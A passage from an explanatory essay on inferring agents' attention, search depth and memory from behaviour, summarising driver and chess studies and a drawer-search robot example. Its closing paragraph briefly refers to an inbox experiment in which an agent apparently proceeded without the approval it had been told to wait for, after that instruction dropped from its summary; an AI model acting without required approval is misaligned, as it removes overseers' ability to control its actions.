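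*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) infers what a driver ignores from how the driver behaves. If a driver crosses a patch of ice, an observer who assumes full attention will conclude that the driver doesn't mind the risk, but the driver may have left the ice out of the plan. If someone points out the ice, we should expect the driver to avoid it only in the second case.

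The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention and tried to recover those habits from 125 trips each. They recovered habits of attention to traffic cones more accurately than habits of attention to parked cars. Hitting a cone carried a small penalty, and hitting a parked car carried one ten times as large. The larger penalty usually gives even a driver who tends to overlook parked cars enough reason to notice them, so the habit seldom shows. The simulated drivers also chose what to attend to in exactly the way the method assumed, so the estimates may be less accurate for real drivers.

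### Inferring how far an agent looks ahead

An agent's limited computing time can mislead an observer in a similar way. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue one when the way to the orange one is hard to find. Researchers usually model such choices as random errors around the best action. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas instead model the agent as running a search and stopping early, and they estimate from its behaviour how long it searches.

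This was tested on three tasks. The table shows how often each method predicted the agent's next move or, in the colour game, which colour a speaker was describing.

| Task | Estimated search length | Closest rival with an estimated setting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents in mazes | 44% | 20% |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
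| Human chess, players grouped by rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |

The large gain in the mazes is weak evidence, because the researchers generated those agents with the same kind of search that their method assumes. The rival method also scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four directions. With real people, the method improved chess predictions slightly and made no clear difference in the colour game.

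In chess, the estimated search was longer for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. An observer could use this estimate to judge whether a player made a bad move for lack of time, even if it hardly helps predict the next move.

### When a smaller memory makes an agent easier to predict

Whether an agent's smaller memory helps an observer predict it depends heavily on the agent's policy. The table shows how often an observer can predict which drawer the searching robot will check next, if the observer knows the robot's policy and has watched the whole search so far.

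| What the robot remembers | Which drawer it opens next | Agent states | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always drawer 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Nothing | Any, at random | 1 | 17% |
| The last drawer | Any other, at random | 7 | 19% |
| Every searched drawer | Any other, at random | 64 | 29% |
| The last drawer | The next in order | 7 | 100% |

Among the robots that choose at random, those with more memory are easier to predict because they have fewer drawers left to choose from. For a robot with no memory, the randomness that keeps it from getting stuck on one drawer also makes it hard to predict. The orderly search is efficient and fully predictable.

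A small memory does help an observer who arrives late. If the orderly robot has just opened drawer 3, the observer knows everything the robot remembers. To know as much about the robot with 64 states, the observer must have watched the search from the beginning. A known limit on memory also makes complete testing possible in principle, though testing anything beyond a very small machine may still take too long.

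The number of possible observations can affect how hard an agent is to predict as much as the size of its memory does. An agent with a deterministic memoryless policy always responds to the same observation in the same way, so one test per observation would reveal its whole policy. But if its observations are camera images, almost every image is new, and the tester has to guess how the agent will respond to images that weren't tested.

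An observer who remembers more than the agent can also mispredict what the agent will do by assuming that it remembers the same things. In the inbox experiment, someone who had read the whole session might have expected the agent to wait for approval. They could have made a better prediction by checking whether the summary still contained the instruction to wait.
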